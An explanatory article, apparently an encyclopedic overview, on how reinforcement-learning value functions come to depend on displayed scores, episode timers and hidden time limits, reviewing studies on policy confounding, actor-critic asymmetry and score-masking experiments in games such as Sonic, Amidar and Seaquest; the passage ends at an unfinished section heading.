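# Value functions that rely on displayed scores, episode timers and hidden time limits

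## What does a value function predict, and when is a cue it uses spurious?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At every step the agent receives an observation, such as a frame of a video game, and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new observation and a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Many agents also learn a value function, which takes in the observation and outputs a number predicting how much reward is still to come. Training uses this prediction to improve the policy. Researchers also treat it as evidence of what the agent expects or pursues.

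A value function's prediction can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with the task. A game may show the running score on screen, a timer may count down to the end of the episode (one complete run of the task), or the training software may stop every episode at a time limit that appears nowhere in the agent's input. All of these tend to correlate with the amount of reward left, so a value function can come to depend on them. If the display then disappears or the limit changes, the output may still look like a prediction but no longer be related to reward.

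### Return, value and advantage

A value function predicts the return, which is the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, gives a worked case. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The overview also gives γ a second interpretation, as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. An agent with γ = 0.95 then has an expected life of about 20 steps, or two seconds if a step lasts a tenth of a second. Some assumption about time is therefore built into a discounted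 value before any clock enters the picture.

The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected return from that state when the agent follows π from then on:

V(s) = E[G | s, π]

Because value is defined for a particular policy, the same place can have different values for different agents. A ledge above a pit has a high value for an agent that never slips and a low one for an agent that often does. A low output may therefore mean that the place is dangerous, or only that the policy handles it badly.

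The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. If the policy earns 5 on average from here, and jumping now would earn 7, then jumping has an advantage of +2. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that each training update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Methods that work this way learn both a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic, which helps to estimate advantages.

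A competent actor-critic agent can have a critic that relies on odd cues. The critic shapes the actor during training but does not choose the actions. (In Q-learning, by contrast, the agent estimates a value for each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate.) A poor critic also need not spoil the policy. Schulman and colleagues show that one version of their advantage estimate, which combines the full observed return with the critic's output as a baseline, is noisy but introduces no additional bias, however inaccurate the critic is.

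### Two targets for training a critic

Nobody hands the critic the true expected return, so training needs a substitute to push its output towards. The Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends, adds up the discounted rewards that actually followed, and uses that total. Bootstrapping waits only one step. It takes the reward just received and adds the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state:

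target = r + γV(next state)

Suppose γ = 0.9, the critic outputs 0.5 for the current state, and the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and then the episode ends. The Monte Carlo target is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If the critic outputs 0.8 for the next state, the bootstrapped target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Either way, training moves the output part of the way from 0.5 towards the target.

The observed return is an unbiased but noisy sample of what the critic is meant to predict, because it includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. The bootstrapped target is less noisy, but it is biased by the critic's existing errors. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem, since more data can average out noise but may never remove bias. Their method blends short and long targets. Bootstrapping also requires a value for the next state, and the formula above doesn't make clear what to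 use when the episode has just stopped.

### What the agent observes and how episodes end

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an introductory course on reinforcement learning, defines a state as a complete description of the situation and an observation as a description that may leave things out. An environment is fully observed if the agent receives the whole state. For example, a simple grid with a fixed goal and no time limit is fully observed if the agent receives its exact cell. A maze is partially observed if the agent sees only what is in front of it.

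Under partial observability, situations with different values can look identical to the agent, which is called state aliasing. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a door whose image could come from many places in a building. Suppose the expected return is 0.9 at a door near the exit and 0.1 at an identical door far from it, and the agent meets both equally often. A critic that receives only the current image must give both doors the same value, and the value that minimises its squared error is 0.5, which is wrong for both. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) points out that two states that differ only in their remaining time are also aliased if the task ends at a fixed step and the agent has no information about the time left.

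An episode terminates when the task itself ends and no more reward is possible, as when a walking robot falls over. It is truncated when something outside the task stops it while reward could have continued, as when the simulator resets the robot after 1,000 steps even though it is still walking well. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a software interface that connects agents to their environments. The foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the interface now reports termination and truncation separately. Older versions gave a single "done" signal, and many users treated every "done" as a termination. Doing so sets the value of the last state to zero, which is correct for a terminal state but wrong for a truncated episode, where the target should still include the critic's estimate for that state.

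A time limit can be a legitimate cue or a spurious one. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* classes a limit as termination when it is inherent to the task, and in that case requires the observation to include some representation of the time remaining. Whether the limit is part of the task is separate from whether the agent can see it, and the combinations affect the critic differently.

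| | Remaining time is in the input | Remaining time is not in the input |
|---|---|---|
| **The task really ends at the limit** | The critic can correctly predict less reward as the end approaches | Situations with different values look alike, and the critic averages over them |
| **The limit is only a training convenience** | The critic can learn a countdown if training treats the cut-off as a real end | The critic needs no clock, but its forecasts are distorted if training treats the cut-off as a real end |

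### Why observers read values

A value reading is the output of a trained value function, taken by an observer as evidence of what the agent expects. It is useful because an agent's actions often don't reveal what it was responding to, whereas the critic gives a continually updated estimate of the agent's prospects. A sudden rise suggests that something in the scene signaled better prospects, and a sudden fall suggests that something signaled worse ones. An observer can then ask which part of the scene was responsible. Researchers did this for an agent playing the platform game CoinRun, tracing its value output to coins, enemies and obstacles.

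A critic's output is not enough to show what the agent pursues. The critic predicts reward, so anything that accompanies reward can raise its output, whether or not the policy steers towards it. For example, the output might rise whenever a coin comes into view even if the agent isn't seeking coins. The actor and the critic may also rely on different features. They often share much of one network, so some overlap is likely, but the critic's output could depend on the score while the actor's depends on the enemies.

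### The score, the clock and the hidden limit

The displayed score is roughly the sum of past rewards, while the return is a sum of future rewards. In many games the digits on the screen don't affect later play, so an experimenter could repaint them without changing the rewards still available. They help predict the return because a high score usually means the agent is far into the game, at a particular part with a particular amount of reward left. But if a game grants an extra life at 10,000 points, the score is part of the state and a good critic should use it.

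A clock can be a visible timer, a frame counter, a step count the network keeps internally, or something nobody designed as a clock. Pardo and colleagues mention forward distance as an observation that correlates with time, since a robot running at a steady speed is usually at about the same place after the same number of steps.

The critic cannot read a time limit that is missing from its input, so the limit affects its predictions only indirectly. It changes the rewards that follow each observation, and therefore the training targets. The critic's predictions then average over different amounts of remaining time, or depend on a visible feature that happens to track time.

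### Spurious relative to a change

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it has no causal link behind it and arises from chance or from a third variable that affects both. That definition is too strict for forecasting, because such a correlation can still be useful for prediction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but both depend on the phase of the moon, so night-time brightness would be a usable predictor of the tide for as long as the moon keeps its orbit.

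Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature and found that very few papers used a formal causal definition of spuriousness. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious if it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise to new data, was one a human would not use, or caused social harm. A cue can be spurious by one of these standards but not by another. For example, human players often look at the score and the timer, so neither cue would be spurious by the standard of what a human would use.

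A cue used by a value function is best called spurious if it predicts return in training but stops doing so after a change expected at deployment. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) similarly describes the problem as a relationship that becomes inconsistent between the training and testing environments. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) notes that a model that relies on such a relationship can do worse than random guessing once it shifts. Calling a cue spurious therefore requires specifying the change. For example, the displayed score may be spurious relative to a version of the game that hides it, but reliable relative to one that only redraws the background.

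A change to the environment can lower an agent's return even when it introduces no new situations. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, built a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. The agent can remember the signal, but after enough training it has little need to, because it always takes one path after green and another after purple, so its location alone shows which goal is correct. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. Average return over ten trials dropped, even though the resulting routes were all possible in the original maze. The link between location and the correct goal is an example of policy confounding, a correlation between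 observations and reward that exists only because the agent keeps following the same trajectories.

The experiment measured the agents' returns, not their critics' outputs, but it has a fairly direct implication for value predictions. If an agent saw green and then slid onto the purple path, a critic that relied on location alone would still predict about +1 just before the purple goal, where the agent would receive −1. Suau and colleagues treat timers as the same kind of cue as location. If the agent always does the same things in the same order in a predictable environment, the step count identifies the situation, but only until something delays the agent.

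Remaining time is the clearest example of a cue whose legitimacy depends on the task. If the task really ends at the time limit, remaining time is a legitimate part of the state, because with one step left the agent can collect at most one more reward, and a critic that ignored this would be wrong. If the limit is only a convenience for training and is removed at deployment, relying on remaining time is spurious. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to cover ground in episodes of 300 steps, with the remaining time in its input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, a "photo finish" that gained some extra distance. This is a good strategy for a 300-step race, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

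### Wrong forecasts and forecasts that will not last

Two failures are easy to confuse. The first is a wrong forecast, such as the critic's output of 0.5 at both doors. The training data are enough to expose it, because grouping the episodes by door gives observed returns near 0.9 and 0.1. The second is a forecast that is right for a reason that will not last, which the training data do not expose in this way.

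Suppose a game has ten levels worth 10 points each, the agent always finishes, and there is no discounting. One critic identifies the current level and predicts the return from the number of levels left. Another subtracts the displayed score from 100. At the start of the eighth level, the display shows 70 and both critics correctly output 30. They agree on every frame of every training episode and of new episodes from the same game, so comparing their predictions with returns on those episodes cannot distinguish them. If the display is reset to zero at the start of the eighth level and nothing else changes, the first critic still correctly outputs 30, but the second outputs 100.

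## Why does learning to predict value favour cues that track progress?

When two critics fit the training data equally well, which one a network learns depends on the information needed to predict value and the features that provide it. Predicting value usually requires estimating how much of the episode remains, even when choosing an action does not. Once an agent settles into a routine, almost anything that changes steadily along its route can provide that estimate, including a clock or a score.

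### Two levels with the same first move

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two levels of Ninja, a platform game. Ninja belongs to Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games whose levels a program generates. The two levels open with essentially the same scene, except that one has a black background and the other a blue one. The goal is always to the right, so the correct first move is the same in both. A trained agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue level in 50. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. With an assumed discount factor of 0.99, the starting values are:

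V(black) = 10 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 7.86

V(blue) = 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.05

The end of the level is off screen at the start, so a critic that ignored the background would have to give both openings the same value. If the agent meets the two levels equally often, the best single output is 6.95, which is wrong by 0.90 each time and has a mean squared error of 0.82. A critic can remove that error by learning that a black background means a short level. The policy gains nothing from this, because the right move doesn't depend on the level's length. Raileanu and Fergus call this difference between what the critic and the policy need the policy-value asymmetry. The link between colour and length is also spurious, because a new level with a black background may be any length.

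The assumed discount factor exaggerates the gap. Raileanu and Fergus used γ = 0.999 in their Procgen experiments, which gives values of 9.76 and 9.51, a difference of 0.25 instead of 1.81. The incentive to memorise the background is therefore weaker, but not negligible. Levels also differ in difficulty, and frequent failure on a level lowers the value an agent learns for it.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example without misleading scenery. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The correct action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but the value depends on how many parts are left to inspect, since each offers another reward. A perfect critic therefore has to encode something close to a count of the remaining parts, which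 a perfect policy can ignore.

### What trained critics encode

Raileanu and Fergus trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method, and plotted the critic's output over the course of a Ninja level. After training on 200 levels, the output rose almost linearly with the number of steps taken. This rise was accurate because, at γ = 0.999, each step towards the goal adds about 0.01 to a value a little below 10. But similar-looking views in different levels have different values, so the network must have used level-specific details to distinguish them. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no linear trend. The same contrast appeared in examples from three other games, CoinRun, Climber and Jumper.

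Each of these plots shows a single level, but Raileanu and Fergus also measured how much the predicted values varied across the opening frames of 200 training levels. In the three games they examined, the variation generally shrank as the number of training levels grew, which is what one would expect if the critic was becoming less able to recognise individual levels.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on six training sets, ranging from 200 to 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored better on unseen levels but had a higher value loss, meaning that their critics predicted returns less accurately. This reverses the usual pattern in a single environment, where better agents tend to have more accurate critics. They take this as evidence that accurate value prediction relies on memorised details that harm generalisation. The correlation alone can't establish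 this, because the number of levels may drive both results. More levels give the policy more varied experience and the critic more to memorise.

Adding training levels may at first make the critic rely more on memory, then less once there are too many levels to memorise. This would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the "stiffness" of value networks, which is the extent to which an update that improves the prediction for one state also improves it for others. Stiffness fell as they increased the number of training levels up to 200, and they interpreted this as more memorisation. Raileanu and Fergus, using a different measure, found less memorisation as the number of levels increased from 200.

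Garcin and colleagues tested the asymmetry more directly. They estimated how much information a network's internal features carried about which training level the agent was in, and compared PPO agents whose actor and critic shared features with agents that had a separate network for each. Across Procgen, using separate networks raised this information by 35% in the critic's features and lowered it by 20% in the actor's. This is probably the best evidence that the two tasks favour different information, since neither network had to learn features for both.

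### Keeping the time trend out of the policy

If the actor and critic share a network, details the critic memorises may also influence the policy. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave each its own network. They argue that separation alone is not enough, because the policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, and in earlier work by others a policy network learned poorly without the value loss. In place of that loss, their method, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), also trains the policy network to predict the advantage of the action taken.

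The Ninja levels show why the advantage might be a better target. Suppose the agent can safely wait for one step at the start and then play as before. Waiting delays the reward by one step, so with γ = 0.99 it reduces the value by 1%. The advantage of waiting is then −0.079 in the black level and −0.061 in the blue one, a difference of 0.018, which is a hundredth of the difference between the values. The advantage still depends slightly on the length of the level, but encoding that length would reduce a network's prediction error far less. In Raileanu and Fergus's plots, DAAC's predicted advantages had no clear trend over the episode.

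An extended version, Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (IDAAC), also tries to remove information about time from the policy network. An additional network, the discriminator, receives the features of two observations from the same episode and outputs a probability D that the first one came earlier. Training pushes the policy network's features to minimise

−½ log D − ½ log(1 − D)

which is smallest when D = ½, the point at which the discriminator is only guessing. The value network is exempt from this penalty.

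The table below gives average Procgen scores over ten runs, with PPO's score set to 100. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) is an earlier method that also trains the policy and critic separately.

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Hiding temporal order added only 1.4 points on unseen levels, much less than the standard deviation of about 6. Most of the improvement came from DAAC. When Raileanu and Fergus had DAAC's policy network predict value instead of advantage, performance fell on both training and unseen levels in the four games they highlight. DAAC also beat PPO and PPG on simulated control tasks with distracting video backgrounds, both with and without hiding temporal order.

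Later results make the ranking less certain. Moon and colleagues reran DAAC with the same settings for every game and obtained 136.7 on unseen levels, against 160.3 for PPG. They attribute the discrepancy with the original results to Raileanu and Fergus using different settings for each game, although Raileanu and Fergus's paper lists a single group of settings. Garcin and colleagues found that adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference to performance, and that separate networks improved PPO even without it. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

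They also tested how much the networks' outputs depended on the background, by taking 1,000 observations from each of Ninja, Jumper and Climber and replacing each observation's background with ten others. Overall, the advantages predicted by DAAC and IDAAC changed less than the values predicted by PPO and PPG. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the new methods, because advantages are usually much smaller than values and so have less room to change.

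DAAC's value network kept its nearly linear time trend, which is the most important result for anyone interpreting the critic. The method protects the policy from the cue but doesn't remove the cue from the value predictions.

A critic that recognises individual levels may be good for training. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when a critic can't tell levels apart and outputs the average of their values. In the Ninja example, an output of 6.95 makes every result in the short level look 0.90 better than it was, and every result in the long level 0.90 worse. Training then reinforces some poor actions in the short level and discourages some good ones in the long level.

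Liu and colleagues gave the critic, but not the actor, an arbitrary number identifying the current level. Using a separate critic output for each of 200 training levels raised average normalised return on unseen Procgen levels by 40.8%. In a pole-balancing task with two strengths of gravity, routing all the data to one output removed the benefit, so the extra outputs alone did not explain it. In a simulated walking task, returns collapsed when the actor also received the level number. Level-specific information can evidently help a critic train a policy that generalises. But Liu and colleagues discard the critic after training, whereas an observer who wants value readings in new levels has to keep it.

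### Observing a location and setting it

The asymmetry explains why a critic benefits from information about progress, but not why that information should come from a clock or score, which depends partly on the agent's own behaviour. Suau and colleagues define policy confounding by comparing what a feature predicts when an observer sees it with what it predicts when an experimenter sets it.

Take their maze with the green and purple goals, which they call the Frozen T-Maze, and let L be the agent's location. If a trained agent is standing on the green goal, it has almost certainly seen the green signal, so the observed reward is

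R(L = green goal) = +1

Now suppose an experimenter places the agent on the green goal without regard to the signal. Causal inference, the study of how to distinguish causes from correlations, writes this as do(L = green goal). The reward is

R(do(L = green goal)) = +1 or −1

depending on the signal, with an average of 0 if both signals are equally common. Observing covers only the situations that the policy produces. Setting covers every situation that shares the chosen feature, including those the policy never reaches. A representation, meaning the information that a network retains about its situation, is confounded by the policy if observing and setting it lead to different predictions about the reward or about what comes next.

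The confounding develops during training. While the agent moves at random, its location reveals little about the signal, so the network needs both the location and the signal to predict the reward. Once the signal determines the agent's first action, it also determines every later location. If the routes to the two goals don't overlap, the network can then ignore the signal and still predict the reward correctly on those routes.

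Suau and colleagues observed this in the policy by switching the signal in the network's stored observations, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the agent had correctly learned to depend on the signal in the top right cell of the maze, where it strongly affected the action. By 100,000 steps that effect had disappeared, and the signal affected the action mainly at the start.

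### A repeated route makes a clock or score informative

The same argument applies to time. If an agent repeats one route in a game without randomness, the number of steps taken determines its location, the rewards it has collected and those still to come. A clock is then enough to predict value perfectly, even if the clock has no effect on the game.

Suau and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which the agent observes both its location and the number of steps taken. Only location predicts the next reward when the agent moves at random, but the step count predicts it just as well once the agent repeats the best route. They based the example on earlier saliency maps suggesting that trained agents responded to a game's timer. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could also keep such a count internally.

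A score can serve the same purpose if it rises along the route. For example, a game might have three gems worth 10 points each and no discounting, with an agent that always collects them at steps 5, 10 and 15.

| Location | Steps taken | Score shown | Points still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Bridge | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Tower | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Exit | 15 | 30 | 0 |

A critic based on location, steps or score would be correct in every row. Their predictions would differ only if something disturbed the routine, and which critics failed would depend on the disturbance. If an obstacle held the agent at the bridge for five more steps, the clock-based critic would output 10 when 20 points remained, while the score-based one would still be right. If the agent missed the first gem and could not go back for it, the score-based critic would output 30 at the bridge when 20 points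 remained, while the clock-based one would be right.

An agent's recent actions, or even its posture, may also be enough to identify how far through an episode it is. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents scored highly on deterministic Atari games by memorising sequences of actions.

### Which agents lose the information they need

Suau and colleagues expected confounding to be worst when an agent trains only on its latest behaviour. PPO does this, collecting new trajectories with its current policy before each round of updates. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead learns the value of each action from a replay buffer, which stores past experience, including that of older policies.

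The experiments used the Frozen T-Maze and two other small gridworlds. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near the start of a corridor and then opens a door at the far end. It always has the key by the time it nears the door, so it can learn to ignore whether it is holding one. In the test version, it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent learns to cross along the top row and can ignore the part of its input that indicates the row. In the test version, a sign forces it into the bottom row. The agent observes its full state throughout Diversion, so policy confounding doesn't require hidden information.

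PPO's return in the test versions at first rose with its return in training, then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN performed optimally in both versions of all three tasks, but its advantage depended on the size of its replay buffer. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN continued to generalise when the buffer stored the last 100,000 experiences. Its test performance declined when the buffer stored only the last 10,000, because it had filled with nearly identical trajectories.

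Adding randomness helped in some cases. DQN could generalise in the Frozen T-Maze even with the small buffer if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. PPO's test performance there stopped getting worse when random actions replaced 20% of its chosen ones. The same kind of noise helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door. This may be because the layout of Key2Door's corridor keeps location and key correlated even without a fixed policy. In a later calculation for a similar version of Key2Door, an agent moving completely at random still had the key 83% of the time when it was next to the door.

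Suau and colleagues present these gridworlds as illustrations and leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings. The closest larger experiment is in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023), which started agents from states that other agents had reached. Well-trained agents controlling simulated robots often performed badly from these states. Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding, in which the agents had overfitted to their own postures. The result fits that explanation, but an agent may also do badly in an unfamiliar posture because it never practised recovering from it. The Procgen studies by Garcin, Liu and their colleagues are larger still, but they test the effect of differences between levels rather than of repeated routes.

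### Can the advantage function break the habit?

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that a standard part of actor-critic training already counteracts policy confounding. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after taking action a in situation s. Training can weight each policy update by Q, or by the advantage, which subtracts the critic's estimate of the average return. Now suppose the network treats several situations as the same, for example because it represents only location. Its value estimate is then an average over all of them:

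V = pQ(s, a) + (1 − p)Q̄

Here p is how often this exact combination of situation and action occurs among those the network treats as the same, and Q̄ is the average for all the other combinations. Subtracting V from Q(s, a) gives Suau's theorem:

A(s, a) = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̄)

The more often a combination occurs, the closer 1 − p is to zero and the smaller the update. Suau calculates the effect in Key2Door for an agent that is next to the door and whose network represents only its location. Moving right earns 1 with the key and 0 without it, so Q is always 1 or 0, but the advantages change as the agent improves.

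| Probability of choosing the best action | Probability of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

An update weighted by Q keeps reinforcing "move right at this location" at full strength, although nearly every example now comes from an agent with the key. Weighting by the advantage instead almost stops reinforcing this common case, while the rare example without the key produces a strong update in the opposite direction. This favours a network that keeps distinguishing between having the key and not having it.

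With unlimited data, both weightings would give exactly the same policy update, so the theorem doesn't mean that the advantage changes the direction of learning on average. The advantage helps because real training uses small batches, which may contain no examples of the rare case.

Suau tested the idea in the same three gridworlds, with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-learning method. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while agents trained on Q did well only in the original. Larger batches helped the Q-trained agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

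Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which removes the benefit by restoring the strength of the common updates that the factor 1 − p had reduced. PPO agents trained with this rescaling did badly in the altered gridworlds. Suau suggests that the rescaling explains why PPO failed in the earlier experiments even though it already used advantages. The theorem also requires Q to come at least partly from observed returns. If a network estimates Q entirely from the same incomplete representation, the result no longer holds in its current form. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments and does not guarantee that the resulting representation will be causal.

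Even where the advantage protects the policy, it may not correct the critic. In the last row of the table, a critic that represents only location outputs about 0.994 next to the door, but the agent's true expected return there without the key is about 0.68, because it usually has to go back for the key first. The critic overestimates the return because it ignores the key. This error makes the advantage of moving right without the key strongly negative, which teaches the policy to check for the key.

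## Do trained networks use the score or timer shown on the screen?

Some trained networks respond to the score or timer on the screen, and one agent learned to play with nothing else in its input. But most of the experiments measured how well agents played, which is only indirect evidence about the critic because the actor may use different cues. Most of the agents date from 2016 to 2020 and used small networks, so the results don't establish what current agents do.

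### Hiding or altering the display

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Sonic the Hedgehog, a platform game, and rewarded them for advancing through the level. They trained the agents on 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, and kept 11 unseen levels for testing. They then made saliency maps, which are heat maps that show which parts of an image a network's output is most sensitive to. The maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. The background scrolls backwards as Sonic runs forwards, so it also tracks progress.

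Song and colleagues next trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, not Sonic, the ground or any obstacles. It still reached 5,000. The scoreboard was evidently enough to guide a memorised sequence of moves through the training levels, but the experiment doesn't measure how much an agent uses the scoreboard when it can also see the rest of the screen.

In a second comparison, Song and colleagues tested this more directly by covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. They did this with two image-processing networks, the small NatureCNN and the deeper IMPALA.

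| Network | Test reward with scoreboard | Test reward without scoreboard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | +8.5% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | +10.6% |

The gains are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. Hiding the display helped on new levels, as one would expect if the agents had been relying on a cue that did not carry over. But test reward remained far below 5,000, although the two totals are not strictly comparable because the test episodes began from various starting positions. The scoreboard was probably one of several such cues, including the clouds, which were still visible.

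The rectangle hid the scoreboard from both the policy and the critic, so the improvement could have come through either. The policy may have stopped memorising which moves to make at each clock reading, or the critic may have given the policy a better training signal, and test reward alone can't distinguish these explanations.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed the display after training an agent to play Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player covers the paths of a board while avoiding enemies. Saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Since the game is deterministic, one explanation was that the agent had learned which moves go with which scores and used the score to navigate the board.

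Atrey and colleagues tested this by altering the score in four ways. They averaged the results over 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 time steps of play. The last column gives the correlations between changes in the agent's reward and changes in the saliency of the score.

| Alteration | What the display showed | Correlation between changes in reward and saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | The score dropped to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
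| Random | A new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed | One number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Decremented | 3,000 at first, then 1 to 20 less at every step | 0.119 |

All four alterations changed the reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The two disordered displays (the resets and the random numbers) did the most harm. But under all four, the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in the original game, so no one could have predicted from the saliency maps alone which displays would damage play.

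The correlations are weak, with the largest accounting for about 7.5% of the variation. Atrey and colleagues describe them as statistically insignificant for all but one alteration, but their appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. These p-values match a calculation that treats about 1,000 time steps as independent observations. Successive steps of a game are far from independent, so the p-values are probably too small, and the size of the correlations is a better guide. Two other ways of computing saliency also gave weak correlations, some slightly negative.

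### Why a fixed or falling score did less harm

A simple lookup of moves by score probably doesn't explain the agent's behavior, or at least not fully. If the agent had played that way, a fixed score should have been disastrous, because it would have kept the agent at the same entry in the lookup table for the whole game. A score that fell from 3,000 should also have misled it badly, because it reverses the usual relationship between score and progress. Yet both did less harm than the disordered scores.

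The more harmful displays all changed in sudden jumps. Agents of this kind usually receive the last few frames together, and a score that jumps from 140 to 0 creates a combination of frames that would hardly ever occur in training. The jumps may have disturbed the network much as any large flicker on the screen would. The falling score also changed at every step, but by small amounts, so constant change alone doesn't seem to explain the damage.

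A drop in reward could therefore occur because the network uses the score as information about progress, or because unfamiliar pixels disrupt it, though there may be other explanations. An experimenter could help separate these two by adding an equally abrupt flicker to a part of the screen that carries no information. The fixed and falling scores still affected play somewhat, so the network didn't ignore the display entirely.

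We can learn even less about the critic from the fixed-score results. With the display stuck at 0, a critic that subtracts the score from the usual final total, like the one in the ten-level example, would become steadily less accurate even if the agent played perfectly. Atrey and colleagues trained their agent with an actor-critic method, so it had a critic, but they recorded reward and saliency rather than the critic's predictions.

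### Predicting reward from a change in the score

Another experiment directly examined networks' predictions, but of immediate reward rather than value. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used examples of an expert agent's play to train networks to predict the reward for the current step. Researchers use learned reward functions when they can't write down the reward they want, but in this experiment the correct reward was known. It was 1 whenever the player scored and 0 otherwise. Each network received the four latest frames of the game.

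Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the image at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, the prediction depended most on the ball's position. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies, it depended most on the score display.

A delay of one time step caused the difference. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same frame as the reward, so the network only had to detect that the digits had changed. Breakout updates it one step later, which is too late to help with the prediction. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the input of the trained networks, the predictions for Breakout stayed the same but those for Seaquest became much noisier.

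This delay would matter much less to a value function. A change in the score shows the reward that has just arrived, which no longer counts towards the return. A critic would estimate future rewards from the total score, and a display that is one step late leaves out only the latest points. A critic for Breakout could therefore rely on the score even though the reward network did not. The reward network's reliance on the score in Seaquest also does not prove that a critic for that game would rely on it.

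Michaud and colleagues also trained PPO agents for 10 million steps, with the score either visible or removed. Some agents trained on the true reward and others on the output of the learned reward function, which was trained on frames that included the score. The table gives each agent's true return.

| Game | Reward used for training | Score visible | Score removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
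| Breakout | True | 360.3 | 258.5 | −28% |
| Breakout | Learned | 141.9 | 90.1 | −37% |
| Seaquest | True | 1,746.0 | 934.0 | −47% |
| Seaquest | Learned | 712.0 | 540.0 | −24% |

The learned reward function became noisier when the score was hidden, but the table does not show that it became a worse guide for training relative to the true reward. In Seaquest, the learned reward produced 41% of the return achieved with the true reward when the score was visible, and 58% when it was hidden. Agents trained on the true reward lost a larger share of their return than the agent in the last row, even though hiding the score did not change their reward. That agent's decline may therefore not be due to its reward function losing its main cue.

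It is less clear why the agents with the true reward did worse. The score may have helped the policy choose moves, or it may have helped the critic predict more accurately during training, which would be indirect evidence of a value function using the score. The difference could also be due to chance, because the table gives one return per condition and no measure of the variation between runs.

Removing the display improved results in Sonic but not in Michaud and colleagues' experiment. These findings are compatible because Song and colleagues tested their Sonic agents on unseen levels, where a memorised link between the display and progress could mislead them. Michaud and colleagues trained and tested in the same game, where the link continued to hold. They still recommend removing the score when testing methods that learn rewards, because a network that can see it may not need to learn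 much about the game.

### What the value output is sensitive to

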